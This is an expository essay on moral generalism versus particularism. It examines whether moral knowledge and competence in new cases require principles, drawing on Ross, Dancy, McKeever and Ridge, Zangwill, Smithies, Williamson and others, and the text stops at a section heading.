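# Whether moral knowledge and competence require moral principles

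## The question and the terms it needs

Moral generalism and moral particularism are two families of views about whether morality needs principles. Generalists hold that moral thought, knowledge or truth depends on moral principles, such as the principle that breaking promises is wrong. Particularists deny this, and many think that trained perception, skill and experience of cases are enough. Most people on both sides agree that some acts really are right or wrong and that people can often tell which, but they disagree about what makes this possible.

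A simple case illustrates the disagreement. A woman has promised to meet a friend for some minor purpose. On the way, she stops to help a stranger injured in a road accident, leaving her friend waiting. Nearly everyone will think she did the right thing. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) discussed a case much like this one in *The Right and the Good*, and observed that people who break a promise for such a reason still feel some compunction and think they should somehow make it up to the friend.

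A judgment about one act or situation, such as "she was right to stop", is a verdict. This one raises three questions:

1. What does knowing the verdict rest on? Perhaps anyone who knows that the woman acted rightly must already know something general, say that helping the badly hurt matters more than keeping trivial appointments. Or perhaps it is enough to see clearly what was at stake on that road.
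2. What can the case teach? Someone who thinks it over might come away with a rule, or with a slightly sharper eye, or with nothing but a memory.
3. What carries the judge to the next case? Next week the promise may be to drive the friend to hospital, and the stranger may only want a hand with a sofa. Most people would judge that case differently, and without much hesitation, even if they had never met anything like it.

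People can agree that the woman should stop and still disagree about why. On G. E. Moore's theory, which Ross was attacking, she should stop because stopping produces more good than arriving on time. On Ross's own account, she has a duty to keep her word and a duty to relieve distress, and here the duty to relieve distress is more pressing. To find a case where the two theories give different verdicts, Ross imagined that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom nobody had promised anything, with all other consequences equal. Moore's theory requires breaking the promise. Ross thought few people would accept this on reflection. Whichever theory is right, the woman's case shows that one verdict can fit several principles, so a correct verdict cannot by itself show which principle the person judging was following,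 or that she was following any.

### What counts as a moral principle

A moral principle is a general claim that links a kind of feature to a moral status and helps to explain that status. It has to do more than summarise past verdicts. Väyrynen (2023) points out in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that if "it is wrong to harm others" were only a record of past harmings, it would not tell us whether harming somebody tomorrow would be wrong. A principle must also be substantive. If "murder" just means wrongful killing, then "murder is always wrong" is true by definition, and a particularist can accept it without conceding anything. Particularists can also accept rules of thumb as reminders of how things have tended to go.

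The requirement that a principle should explain something matters more than it may seem to. Naturalists and non-naturalists about ethics alike generally accept supervenience, the claim that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. So if the woman acted rightly, anyone who did exactly the same thing in a world exactly like hers also acted rightly. Now write N₁ for a complete non-moral description of her act and the world around it, N₂ for a complete description of some other right act, and so on. Join all these descriptions with "or" and call the result N. With M standing for "right", supervenience then yields a true universal generalisation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out in this form:

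$$\forall x\,(Nx \rightarrow Mx)$$

Anything that fits one of the descriptions is right. This claim is both universal and necessary, so it might seem to establish generalism.

Philosophers on both sides deny that a generalisation built on the complete description of a right act is a principle. The description includes many irrelevant facts, such as, in Väyrynen's example, that the act took place east of Hollywood. It may well be too long for anyone to think. Above all, it does not explain why the act is right. Similarly, when a ship hits a bridge and the bridge falls down, a complete description of the scene includes the sunbathers on the bank, but they are no part of why the bridge fell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) adds that these generalisations are massively disjunctive, meaning that they string together a great many alternatives.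 They also don't help anyone judge the case of the hospital and the sofa, since nobody could put it on the list of right acts, or leave it off, without having already judged it. Some generalists do argue from supervenience, but their arguments need further premises about language or knowledge.

In *Moral Conflicts*, R. M. Hare (1978) used the word "principle" less strictly. He distinguished universality from generality. A universal claim applies to everything that fits its description and names no particular person or place. It can still be very specific, and Hare would call it a principle however specific it was. In his sense, almost any considered verdict has a principle behind it. The stricter usage also allows long principles, but what a principle lists must bear on why the act is right.

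Principles can serve two purposes. A standard explains why acts are right or wrong, and a guide helps people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is hopeless as advice, while "have a diversified portfolio" is usable advice. One principle may be both, and Kant seems to have thought of his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, in this way. Many utilitarians instead hold that producing happiness makes acts right, but that ordinary maxims about lying and promising are better guides for daily life.

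Hare wanted simple guides for practical reasons. People have to be able to learn them and then apply them to situations that are never quite alike, often under stress and while tempted to distort their reasoning in their own favour. He asked his audience to imagine driving a car after forgetting everything they had learnt about driving, and deciding afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. Even a simple guide takes judgement to apply. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which someone must decide whether a jeep that forms part of a war memorial counts as a vehicle under the rule "No vehicles in the park".

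A sentence like "breaking promises is wrong" is also ambiguous. It may mean that every act of promise-breaking is wrong overall, or only that breaking a promise counts against an act, which other considerations can still outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, by the leading particularist Jonathan Dancy, calls the first reading absolute and the second contributory. If the woman at the roadside acted rightly, the absolute principle is false, but the contributory principle can still be true and helps explain her compunction.

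Finally, principles differ in how they allow for exceptions. An exceptionless principle holds in every case, with any exceptions written into it. A contributory principle can be exceptionless. In Väyrynen's example, having promised to do something is always a reason to do it, provided that the promise was informed and uncoerced, that it requires nothing impermissible, that the other person has not cancelled it, and so on until the list is complete. Whether such a list is ever complete is disputed. A hedged principle holds other things equal, or in normal conditions, and allows exceptions that it does not list, as in "Other things equal, lying is wrong." Hedging can easily make a principle empty, since "lying is wrong except when it isn't" explains nothing. Defenders of hedged principles reply that biology and psychology seem to contain real laws with exceptions. The reply is fair as far as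 it goes, but they still need to explain what the normal conditions are.

### Holism, enablers and disablers

Much of the modern argument starts from the holism of reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a funny remark. The humour is often a reason to make the remark, but it may also be a reason to keep quiet, or no reason either way. Holists explain this variation by other features of the situation. An audience that will appreciate the joke is an enabler, which lets the humour count as a reason without itself being one. If the remark would also be offensive, the offensiveness may be a disabler, which stops the humour from counting at all.

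Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. The woman's promise to her friend was outweighed, so she still owes the friend an apology. If the friend had extracted the promise by threats, most people would think there was nothing to outweigh, because the threats stopped the promise from counting at all.

Generalists have answered holism in two ways. Some say that the full reason includes the background as well as "it would be funny" or "I promised", so the reason does not vary. Others accept holism and write the enablers and disablers into the principle, as in the long principle about promises above.

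### Three claims that sound alike

McKeever and Ridge (2005), in *The Many Moral Particularisms*, complained that particularism had become hard to assess because the name covered so many different positions. Much of the difficulty comes from confusing three claims: that moral principles exist, that people must use them to judge well, and that people must at least grasp them tacitly, in a way that shapes their judgments even if they cannot state the principles.

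Judging well here means having moral competence, the ability to reach correct verdicts reliably and for the right reasons, including in new cases. Practical wisdom is a high degree of moral competence across a wide range of situations. The phrase "for the right reasons" excludes lucky guesses and also correct verdicts reached only because of an outside incentive. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) remarks that an act does not show kindness if the person needed an outside incentive to do it, such as the rewards of a good reputation. A bystander who stopped at the accident only because a camera crew had arrived would reach the right verdict but show very little competence.

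Principles could exist without anyone needing to use them. Some utilitarians believe this about the principle of utility, and even think that people would do better not to think about it. Dancy's later position, as Väyrynen reports it, is that morality may display patterns worth calling principles but need not, and that moral thought and judgment do not depend on a supply of them. Using general claims also does not show that true standards exist, since a particularist may find it useful to remember that pain has usually been bad.

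The claim about tacit grasp is the least clear of the three. In *The Language of Morals*, Hare (1952) pointed out that trappers know where to set their traps but often cannot explain why, and that drivers know when to change gear without being able to formulate a rule. He concluded that they act on principles they cannot state. His examples show that people who cannot state their principles may still have them, but not that they do, since a particularist would describe the trapper's skill in the same way without the principle. Hare also used the word "principle" very broadly. By his account, even a child who memorises the five rivers of the Punjab has learnt a principle, which is to give those names when asked for them. Learning obviously requires principles in this broad sense, and particularists never meant to deny that.

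### How the debate developed

The dispute is old, though the labels are recent. Aristotle held that generalisations about conduct are true only for the most part and that judging a particular case rests with perception. Scholars still argue about whether this makes him a particularist. Ross quoted the remark about perception in 1930 in defence of a mixed view. He thought there are self-evident principles of "prima facie duty" (keep promises, repair wrongs, relieve distress and several more), each stating what would be a duty if nothing else of moral importance were involved. People come to know them by reflecting on particular cases, much as they learn from pairs of matches and pairs of balls that two and two make four. But he could find no general rules for weighing one duty against another, and he concluded that a verdict about what someone ought to do overall is never more than probable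 opinion. From the 1950s on, Hare gave principles a far larger role in both learning how to act and justifying what one does. McDowell replied in 1979 on Aristotle's behalf. He described virtue as a sensitivity to what situations require, "a sort of perceptual capacity", and argued that anyone who tried to write a moral outlook down as a code would eventually meet a case where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Dancy presented the conclusions of *Moral Reasons* (1993) as the mirror image of Hare's and made holism the centre of the case for particularism, which he restated in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge gave the generalist answer in *Principled Ethics* (2006), arguing that holism is compatible with principles and that moral knowledge itself presupposes principles of some kind.

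### Which evidence bears on which question

Philosophical argument bears most directly on what knowing a verdict rests on. One such argument starts from the because constraint, the requirement that an act with a moral property has it because of other properties, and that people who judge the act must think so. Even if an argument of this kind showed that knowing the woman acted rightly requires some general knowledge, it would not show that she consulted a principle at the roadside or reasoned from one as a premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a parallel with logic. A good reasoner has some grasp of the rule that "if P then Q", together with P, yields Q, but she hardly ever treats that rule as one of her premises. Väyrynen says explicitly that neither side is describing how people actually deliberate. Many generalists allow that some moral agents make no use of principles,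 even implicitly, but doubt that such people could reliably reach the right verdicts.

We can partly learn what a case can teach from the many examples left by judges who reason from precedent and moralists who reason from one settled case to the next. These examples show what people can do with cases and how they defend their verdicts, although the defence someone gives for a verdict may not be what led her to it.

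Psychological experiments come closer to showing what people rely on when they judge a new case, because an experimenter can change one feature at a time and see whether the verdicts change. Machines trained only on judged cases offer a different test. If such a machine does well on new cases, it did not need to be given stated principles to do so. It may still have extracted an unstated principle from the cases, and correct outputs alone do not show whether it has the right reasons, which competence also requires.

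Findings about how minds and machines make moral judgments do not by themselves settle what makes acts right. Even if psychologists established that every sensible person judges by comparing the present case with remembered ones, the production of happiness might still be what makes acts right. A utilitarian who had offered that principle only as a standard of rightness would not have to retract it.

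## Whether knowing that an act is wrong requires knowing a general moral truth

One argument for generalism starts from a point that particularists usually accept: no act is simply wrong. If an act is wrong, something else about it makes it wrong, such as the pain it causes or the promise it breaks. The argument then goes like this:

1. An act that is wrong is wrong because of its other features.
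2. Someone who knows first-hand that the act is wrong must be sensitive to this dependence. She must take the act to be wrong because of some feature it has, and she must not be right about this by luck.
3. She can observe that the act has the feature, but she cannot observe that the feature makes the act wrong.
4. So she must know the link between the feature and the wrongness a priori, which means that her justification for believing in the link does not rest on observing the world.
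5. The link is general. It holds for other acts with the same feature as well as for this one.
6. So anyone who knows first-hand that an act is wrong knows a general moral truth.

Nobody discussed below puts the argument in quite this form. The philosopher Nick Zangwill's "because constraint" supplies the first two steps, and McKeever and Ridge accept something close to the conclusion.

### The because constraint

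Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties* (2017), states the constraint in two parts. Whenever something has a moral property, it has that property because of some natural property. And whoever judges that something has a moral property should think that some natural property makes it so. If Caligula did something bad, then something made it bad, perhaps his pleasure in causing pain for its own sake, and people who condemn the act should have some such basis in mind. By "natural" properties Zangwill mostly means states of mind, such as intentions and pleasures, together with any physical or social facts that help make acts right or wrong. He does not define them as all non-moral properties, because that would include the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, which could not make killing for fun wrong.

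Other norms work the same way. A goal is offside because of where the players stood, and a car is illegally parked because of where and when somebody left it. Zangwill finds it peculiar to condemn somebody without any basis. Saying that Barry is bad because he has blue eyes is prejudiced, but it is less strange than saying that Billy is just bad, for no reason.

The constraint does not require anyone to have a moral theory. People may think it wrong to cut up one healthy patient to save five others and have no idea why. They still have a basis for the verdict, which is that the act involves cutting up one person to save five. Zangwill makes a similar reply to the worry that people are often surer of a verdict than of its basis. Someone may be certain that she should rescue a baby from a burning building before an animal, yet be unable to explain why. Zangwill suspects that her basis is that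 the baby is human. If she really had no basis, he thinks, she should give up the verdict.

Two ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs seem to be exceptions to the constraint. I may believe that Zorro is virtuous because Zak, whose judgment I trust, has told me so. Or I may expect a new resident on a street to be bad because all the residents I have met so far were bad. I don't know in either case which of the person's features matter. Zangwill treats both kinds of belief as derivative. If Zak's opinion is worth having, then Zak, or someone Zak relied on, must have judged Zorro by what Zorro is like. Similarly, someone must have judged the earlier residents individually before I could generalize from them. The argument above is therefore limited to people who know first-hand.

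The word "natural" is contentious. Zangwill wrote a chapter on the constraint for the 2006 collection *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory*. In a review of the collection, Stroud noticed that Zangwill first says that a bad person must be bad because of the way she is in other respects, and then that she must be bad because of natural properties. The first claim is much easier to find in everyday moral thinking. One of Zangwill's examples is Queen Isabella, who was bad in virtue of "bigotry, intolerance, torture, or whatever". Nicholas Sturgeon, his opponent in the collection, doubted that such features have to be non-moral. If Sturgeon is right, a person could satisfy the constraint by thinking that an act was wrong because it was cruel, without ever connecting wrongness to anything she could describe in morally neutral words.

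What makes an act wrong also differs from what justifies someone in believing that it is wrong, and Zangwill warns against confusing the two. The constraint concerns what people must think about an act when they judge it, but it does not imply that the act's natural features are their evidence for the verdict. The second step of the argument is therefore stronger than the constraint, though it is plausible that someone who condemned a wrong act for an irrelevant reason would not know that it was wrong.

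### Whether observation can reveal the link

Zangwill supports the third step by contrasting badness with water. Chemists could identify water by how it looks and behaves, identify H₂O separately, and then discover that the two occur together. He argues that nobody can do the same for badness, because nobody can detect badness by itself and then check which natural properties accompany it. Stroud found this contrast intriguing but thought the route from it to Zangwill's conclusion that "moral judgments, if they are beliefs, are a priori" was tortuous.

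Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, sees no special barrier to knowing that an act is wrong. Some philosophers think that wrongness cannot cause beliefs, because the underlying physical facts are the only causes. Williamson replies that most effects have many causes, at different levels of generality. The wrongness of an act may even match the belief better than the physical details do, since slightly different details would have led to the same belief. This is a good answer to people who think that moral facts have no effects, but Zangwill doesn't think that. He objects only that nobody has separate access to wrongness. Williamson doesn't think that people need separate access. In his view, they recognise that a poisoning was wrong in much the way they recognise that it was premeditated, by responding to the evidence about the case.

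Lane's (2018) doctoral thesis, *A Critique of A Priori Moral Knowledge*, raises a different challenge. To know that drink-driving is wrong, people may need to know the empirical fact that it causes fatal accidents. Many philosophers would say that the moral part of this knowledge, that it is wrong to cause such accidents, needs no empirical support. Lane argues that at least one of the basic moral claims we use to justify the others does need it. Lane's case consists of detailed criticism of four theories, including Henry Sidgwick's theory of self-evident moral axioms, and Lane allows that a priori evidence is often essential. If Lane is right, the third step is false as a claim about all moral knowledge, but it could still be true of the easiest cases, where the feature that makes the act wrong is easy to see.

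### From "because of this" to "whenever this"

Suppose that the judge does know a priori that this act is wrong because of some feature N. The argument still needs the claim that the link is general, and here Zangwill does not go along with it. He denies that "this act is wrong because it is N" implies that every act with N is wrong:

$$\forall x\,(Nx \rightarrow Wx)$$

The features that make one act wrong may also belong to an act that isn't wrong, because a further feature defeats the wrongness. Suppose a man breaks a promise out of laziness, and his act is wrong just because he lazily let his friend down. It would not have been wrong if the friend had obtained the promise by threats. So the absence of threats is necessary for the act to be wrong, but it isn't part of what makes the act wrong. There are indefinitely many such conditions. The features that make the act wrong would guarantee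 wrongness only in combination with the absence of every possible defeater, and nobody has that whole combination in mind when judging the man.

Zangwill does think that a verdict on one case commits people beyond that case. Much moral argument moves from one case to another. Someone who condemns one act has to condemn a similar act or point out a relevant difference. Zangwill thinks that moral argument could not exist if an extreme particularism blocked all such moves, though he adds that they are risky because there may be a difference that nobody has noticed.

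So the judge is committed to the claim that other acts with the same basis are wrong too, unless something about them makes a difference. This claim is general, but it leaves open what would make a difference, and a particularist can accept it as a demand for consistency. Generalists who want a stronger conclusion have to show that people could not tell which differences matter without knowing a principle, and the because constraint does not show this.

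### Deducing the verdict from a principle

In a case Gilbert Harman described in 1977, you round a corner and see young hoodlums pour petrol on a cat and set fire to it. Harman remarks that "you do not need to figure anything out" to know that this is wrong. Smithies adapts this case in *Moral Knowledge by Deduction*, where teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun. If anyone ever knows that an act is wrong, you know it here, but it is difficult to explain how.

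McKeever and Ridge have an answer, which Leibowitz (2014), in *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, reports. They offer it as part of a larger argument about practical wisdom. Applied to the cat, it gives a short deduction:

- It is always wrong to torture a cat just for fun.
- Those teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun.
- Therefore they are doing something wrong.

On this model, you know the exceptionless principle a priori, you know what the teenagers are doing by looking, and you combine the two to reach the verdict that the act is wrong. The model is attractive because it explains how your knowledge can depend on what you see even though you could not learn that the act is wrong by looking alone.

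Smithies has three objections to making the principle a premise. First, the model makes moral knowledge too hard to get. If you witness the murder of an innocent person, you know that this killing is wrong, and you also know that killing is sometimes permissible, as in self-defence. But you may be unable to state a principle that separates the permissible killings from the wrong ones. Second, you would need to know the principle before you could use it. If you deduced it from a more basic principle, you had to know that one too, so eventually you need some moral knowledge that you did not get by inference. Smithies doubts that perception, intuition or emotion can provide it. Third, the model cannot explain how deduction could give anyone their first general principle, because each deduction already uses one.

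Williamson argues that principles can't be the original source of our judgments that particular acts are wrong. To deduce that it was wrong to poison a man called Alex, you would need a premise such as "whatever is D is wrong", where D describes the poisoning in non-moral terms. If D is simple enough for ordinary people to use, the premise will probably have exceptions. Williamson notes, for example, that it would not have been wrong to poison Hitler in 1939. Even with a better D, the basic way to check the premise is to imagine some unspecified act that is D and ask whether it would be wrong, which requires the very ability to judge cases that the deduction was supposed to explain. If every judgment that an act is wrong depended on an earlier judgment of that kind, nobody could make the first one. Williamson allows that people can use principles as premises later, once they can already judge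 cases.

These objections are hard to answer if the principle has to be a premise. They are weaker against a generalist who treats it as a rule of reasoning, like the rules of logic. You could then judge imagined cases before you could state any principle, because your judgments would already conform to one. This does not settle whether conforming to a principle in this way amounts to knowing it.

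### Knowing a contingent fact a priori

Jonathan Dancy, though a particularist, accepts part of the original argument. It is contingent that the teenagers are acting wrongly, since they might have been feeding the cat. For a holist, it is also contingent that a feature counts against an act in a given case, since other circumstances might have stopped it from counting. Leibowitz reports that Dancy nevertheless holds that people know such particular moral facts a priori, without discovering them by purely empirical investigation or deriving them from principles.

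The view sounds less odd if we apply it to the link alone. You have to look round the corner to learn that there is a cat on fire and what the teenagers are doing. You then know, without further observation, that this makes their act wrong here. In reply to the argument at the start, Dancy can accept that you know the link a priori but deny that it is general.

McKeever and Ridge object that a priori knowledge of contingent facts is mysterious. Leibowitz, who defends particularism, finds their criticism compelling. The things we know a priori usually could not have been otherwise, like the truths of arithmetic, so it makes sense that we don't need to check how the world happens to be. Dancy has to explain how we can know something without checking when it could have been otherwise.

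### Deducing the verdict without a principle

Smithies thinks you can deduce that an act is wrong without relying on a general moral principle. For example, you can reason directly from "those teenagers are torturing a cat just for fun" to "they are doing something wrong". He needs three assumptions, none unusual in this debate: that there are some moral facts, that moral facts supervene on non-moral ones, and that we can know some of the non-moral facts on which they supervene. Together with the idea that competent deduction from something you know gives you more knowledge, these assumptions allow for his view that you can get moral knowledge from wholly non-moral premises. This view contradicts Hume's Law, the rule that nobody can infer an "ought" from an "is".

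On Smithies's account, someone who can know that a particular act is wrong can also come to know a general principle, but she doesn't have to know it already. If you suppose that somebody is torturing a cat just for fun, you can deduce that this person is acting wrongly. You can then drop the supposition and conclude that anyone who tortures a cat just for fun acts wrongly. You have now learned a general principle a priori, using the same ability you used to judge the teenagers.

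Smithies defends the account against four objections. The first, suggested by Harman's remark, is that you simply see that the act is wrong, without inferring it. Smithies replies that people also say "I see that my neighbour is home" when they have only seen her car in the drive. They have inferred that she is home, quickly and without noticing. The moral verdict depends on other knowledge in the same way. If a trusted expert told you, misleadingly, that the teenagers were only acting in a play, you would no longer know that they were doing anything wrong.

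The second objection is that non-moral facts rarely entail a moral verdict. "My friend has broken a promise" does not entail "he has done something wrong", because he might have been saving a drowning toddler. We could add that he had no good enough reason, but that is a moral premise. We could instead add that he was not saving a toddler, not appeasing a demon, and so on, but the list would never end. Smithies answers that people know far more than they can list. You know that your office contains no elephants, gorillas or waterfalls, and you knew it before you thought about it. In the same way, you can know that none of the indefinitely many possible excuses applies to your friend. This reply seems right about elephants but is less clear about excuses. You know what an elephant is before you ask whether one is in the room, whereas to know that no excuse applies, you seem to need some sense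 of what would count as an excuse. A generalist will say that having this sense requires principles.

Even if the non-moral facts entail the verdict, the entailment may not be one that lets us deduce the verdict from those facts. Smithies takes an example from Sarah McGrath. Necessarily, whatever contains water contains oxygen, but an ancient scientist who knew that his glass contained water could not have deduced that it contained oxygen. So a necessary connection is not enough. Requiring logical validity would be too strict, since we can deduce that something is coloured from the fact that it is red, and that inference does not depend on logical form. It also doesn't help to say that anyone who understands the word "wrong" must be disposed to make the inference, since J. L. Mackie seems to have understood the word and still thought that nothing is morally wrong.

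Smithies proposes a relation that he calls evidential entailment. One claim evidentially entails another if, whatever your evidence, it is certain that if the first is true then so is the second. Write T for "they are torturing a cat just for fun" and W for "they are doing something wrong". If T evidentially entails W, then for every possible body of evidence e:

$$\Pr(W \mid e) \geq \Pr(T \mid e)$$

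According to Smithies, evidence that makes it likely that someone is torturing a cat always makes it at least as likely that they are acting wrongly. The inference from "water" to "oxygen" fails this test, because an ancient scientist could have good evidence of water and none of oxygen. The inference from "red" to "coloured" passes. Smithies admits that he has no independent criterion to show that moral inferences pass too, but he argues that we can explain moral knowledge better if they do. This gives little reason to change their mind to someone who suspects that "torture" and "wrong" are more like "water" and "oxygen".

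The last objection is that in hard cases, such as the execution of Saddam Hussein, two people may agree on all the non-moral facts and still disagree about whether the act was permissible. If those facts entail the answer, it seems that either of them could deduce it. Smithies replies that they are in a position to know the answer but may not be competent to work it out, much as people who know the axioms of a mathematical theory cannot always prove its theorems. He accepts the consequence that a perfectly rational person would be certain of all the necessary truths of morality, though by ordinary standards nobody is irrational for falling short of that.

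According to Smithies, a person deduces competently if she shows a general disposition that she would not easily have shown unless the premise entailed the conclusion. So the person who knows that the teenagers are acting wrongly has a general disposition to reason well, but she need not know any general truth about cats or cruelty.

### Recognising that the act is wrong

Williamson and McGrath take Harman's remark more literally. According to Smithies, McGrath argues that we can perceive that particular acts are wrong, and that people who explain such knowledge by inference from principles get the order of explanation backwards. Williamson compares moral judgment with other abilities to recognise things. Most people can tell furniture from vehicles and rude behaviour from polite behaviour, usually without step-by-step reasoning. An expert chess player sees that a position is a win for black.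 Williamson says that a morally competent person sometimes sees that a kicking was wrong in the same way.

Smithies objects that if the teenagers turn out to be actors in a play, your mistake was not a visual illusion, since your eyes worked well. Williamson can agree, because he allows that people can see that something is the case even when their visual system alone could not detect it. An expert, for example, can see that a coin is Anglo-Saxon, which takes more than a working visual system.

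Smithies and Williamson agree that you need no principle as a premise, that you don't consciously reason your way to the verdict, and that the verdict depends on evidence about what the teenagers are doing. But Smithies thinks that you make a deduction and that the link is a priori, whereas Williamson thinks that you apply a capacity to assess cases a posteriori. Williamson therefore rejects the inference from "she knows that it is wrong" to "she knows something a priori". On his view, a belief must be safe to count as knowledge, which means roughly that you would not have gone wrong in similar cases. A belief can be safe even if you have never considered a general claim.

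### Leibowitz on the a priori and on everyday explanations

Leibowitz suggests that particularists can allow an a priori element in moral knowledge without accepting exceptionless principles or Dancy's contingent a priori. One candidate he offers is a generic truth such as "lying is wrong-making", which would be true in the way that "tigers have tails" is true even though some tigers have lost theirs. Perhaps such truths are self-evident, as Ross thought his principles of prima facie duty were. They may help explain a verdict about a particular act even though nobody can deduce the verdict from them.

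The other candidate is supervenience, which particularists can accept because a complete description of a right act does not explain why the act is right. Leibowitz considers the objection that people cannot use supervenience to reach verdicts. He replies that McKeever and Ridge are no better off, because they have produced no exceptionless principles that people know and can use.

That is a fair point about the present state of moral philosophy, but supervenience still looks like a poor substitute. We know a priori that some complete description of the teenagers' act guarantees its moral status, but we can't tell a priori from supervenience alone whether that status is right or wrong. A principle against torturing cats for fun would at least settle that.

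Leibowitz's other point supports particularism more strongly. He distinguishes explaining why an act is right from explaining how Jane knows that it is right. If John knows that Jim is distressed, we might explain how he knows by saying that he knows Jim has had bad news, noticed that Jim was restless, or heard it from Bill, who is reliable. Jim's brain state may explain his distress, but it would be strange to cite it to explain how John knows. Similarly, we might explain how Jane knows that an act was right by saying that she knows it was compassionate, that she looked carefully at what was at stake, that she is a sensitive person, or that she heard it from Berta, who is also reliable. People accept these answers even though none of them guarantees that Jane knows and none mentions an exceptionless principle.

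In some of them, Jane knows something that makes the act right, such as that it was compassionate. According to Leibowitz, she then needs a principle about compassion only if compassion needs a principle to explain why the act was right. If particularists can explain rightness without exceptionless principles, they can explain Jane's knowledge too, and moral knowledge poses no new problem for them.

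A critic may say that the everyday answers work only because listeners fill in the missing principle. Leibowitz replies that listeners can hardly be filling in exceptionless principles that nobody has yet found. But his reply doesn't rule out that they fill in something looser, such as "compassionate acts are usually right". He also grants that his explanations won't satisfy a sceptic, because they assume that Jane does know.

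### Principles as generics

If the general truths people know are loose, it matters what people can do with them. Thakral (2023), in *Moral Principles as Generics*, argues that ordinary principles such as "stealing is wrong" are what linguists call generics, like "tigers are striped". Generics can be true despite counterexamples, and unlike claims about all, most or some things of a kind, they don't indicate how many cases fit them. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred is infected, and they reject "books are paperbacks" although most books are. Similarly, "stealing is wrong" would be a strange answer to someone who asked how many thefts are wrong.

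Thakral allows that some generics may have no exceptions. "Bishops move diagonally" is one, and a principle against torturing babies may be another. So "torturing cats for fun is wrong" could be a generic and still hold in every case. But knowing the generic is not enough to know that it holds in every case.

If you know that frogs jump and that Kermit is a frog, it seems reasonable to conclude that Kermit jumps. But if you know that mosquitoes carry West Nile virus and that Buzzy is a mosquito, it would be rash to conclude that Buzzy carries the virus. Thakral thinks the difference comes from what we know about how many frogs jump and how few mosquitoes are infected, and that the generic statements themselves contribute very little. Psychologists have found that people do draw conclusions about individuals from generic statements, whatever they believe about how common the trait is, but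 Thakral's claim is about how people ought to reason.

If moral principles are generics, knowing a principle does not by itself give anyone robust support for a particular verdict. Thakral rejects both the view that people should deduce verdicts from principles and the weaker view that principles support verdicts by default, until some exception turns up. This goes further than many particularists would. The claim is most convincing for someone who knows only the generic, but most of us also know a good deal about which thefts are excusable and how rare they are. Thakral accepts that what a generic supports may depend on accompanying information, and insists only that the support should not be attributed to the generic.

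Generics can still explain particular cases. For example, Tigger is striped because he is a tiger, and tigers are striped. Moral knowledge may also start with generics, since children master them before words like "all" and "most", and parents use them constantly when talking to children. Someone who learned as a child that hurting animals is wrong can therefore readily explain why the teenagers are acting wrongly. On Thakral's view, though, most of her justification for believing that they are acting wrongly has to come from something other than that generic.

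## Whether judging unfamiliar situations requires a complete set of principles

Competent people reach correct moral verdicts even in situations that nobody prepared them for. McKeever and Ridge think that only principles can explain this ability. Perhaps nobody needs a principle in easy cases, such as knowing that it is wrong to burn a cat for fun. But they argue first that ordinary moral knowledge presupposes principles that allow for exceptions, and then that practical wisdom presupposes something much stronger, a complete set of exceptionless principles small enough for a person to learn.

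Ridge and McKeever argue in *Principled Ethics* that if moral knowledge and practical wisdom are possible, people can and should codify all of morality in a manageable set of principles. They think moral theory is still working towards a complete set, and they call their view "generalism as a regulative ideal".

### Verdicts on limited information

Suppose Ann borrows a book from Tom and promises to return it on Friday. On Friday morning she knows that she should take it back, even though she hasn't checked, for example, whether Tom has decided to let her keep it or plans to hit somebody with it. Anyone who thinks that people have moral knowledge at all, as particularists do, should agree that Ann knows this.

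Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, a review of *Principled Ethics*, summarises McKeever and Ridge's argument about such cases. People reach moral verdicts from short, incomplete descriptions. If there were no true hedged principles, a short description could never justify a verdict, because anything left out might reverse it. McKeever and Ridge conclude that there must be some hedged principles, which they call default principles. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, also headed *Principled Ethics*, quotes one about pleasure. Put plainly, if an act would be pleasant, and no other feature of the situation explains why that is not a reason to do it, then that is a reason to do it. Ann would need a similar principle about promises.

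This means something more than that a promise is a reason except when it isn't. If a promise doesn't count, something must explain why not, whereas nobody needs an explanation of why it doesn't matter that Ann's shoelaces are red. Väyrynen draws much the same contrast between shoelaces and pain, and adds that red shoelaces can matter in odd circumstances, for example as a signal to an accomplice in a crime.

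Some particularists say that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not, because only shoelace colour needs an enabler. McKeever and Ridge (2007) make this contrast harder to draw in *Turning on Default Reasons*, where they argue that "needs an enabler" and "can be disabled" describe the same thing, since the absence of an enabler disables a reason. But then Ann's lack of an accomplice explains why her red laces don't matter. A default principle about red laces would be true, though useless, because something would explain every case in which red laces were not a reason. McKeever and Ridge avoid this result by denying that shoelace colour is ever a reason in its own right. So the content of their default principles depends on a prior view about what can be a reason at all.

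Schroeder doubts that a justified verdict needs even a hedged principle behind it. People who have seen a hundred swans, all white, may be justified in concluding that all swans are white. It is far from clear that their conclusion depends on a true principle that, other things equal, a hundred white swans mean that all swans are white. Ann has seen many promises that people ought to have kept, and Schroeder asks why she can't reason in the same way. He assumes that McKeever and Ridge would want to distinguish the two cases, but he isn't sure how they would.

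They could say that Ann can't observe that a promise counts, as she can that a swan is white, so she must already have judged each promise in her sample. This is a real difference, but it only shows that moral knowledge can't begin with induction. If Ann was able to judge the earlier promises without a principle, she can also generalise from them without one.

Väyrynen also worries that a record of past cases seems too weak to support reliable verdicts, since the next case could go either way. The same is true of predicting the next swan's colour from past swans, yet people reasonably do so, although this depends on swans being fairly regular in colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly describes the generalist argument as holding that sensitivity and skill can only work if the moral landscape has enough of a pattern. Particularists can accept that there is some pattern, but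 they deny that it has to take the form of principles.

### Removing the hedges

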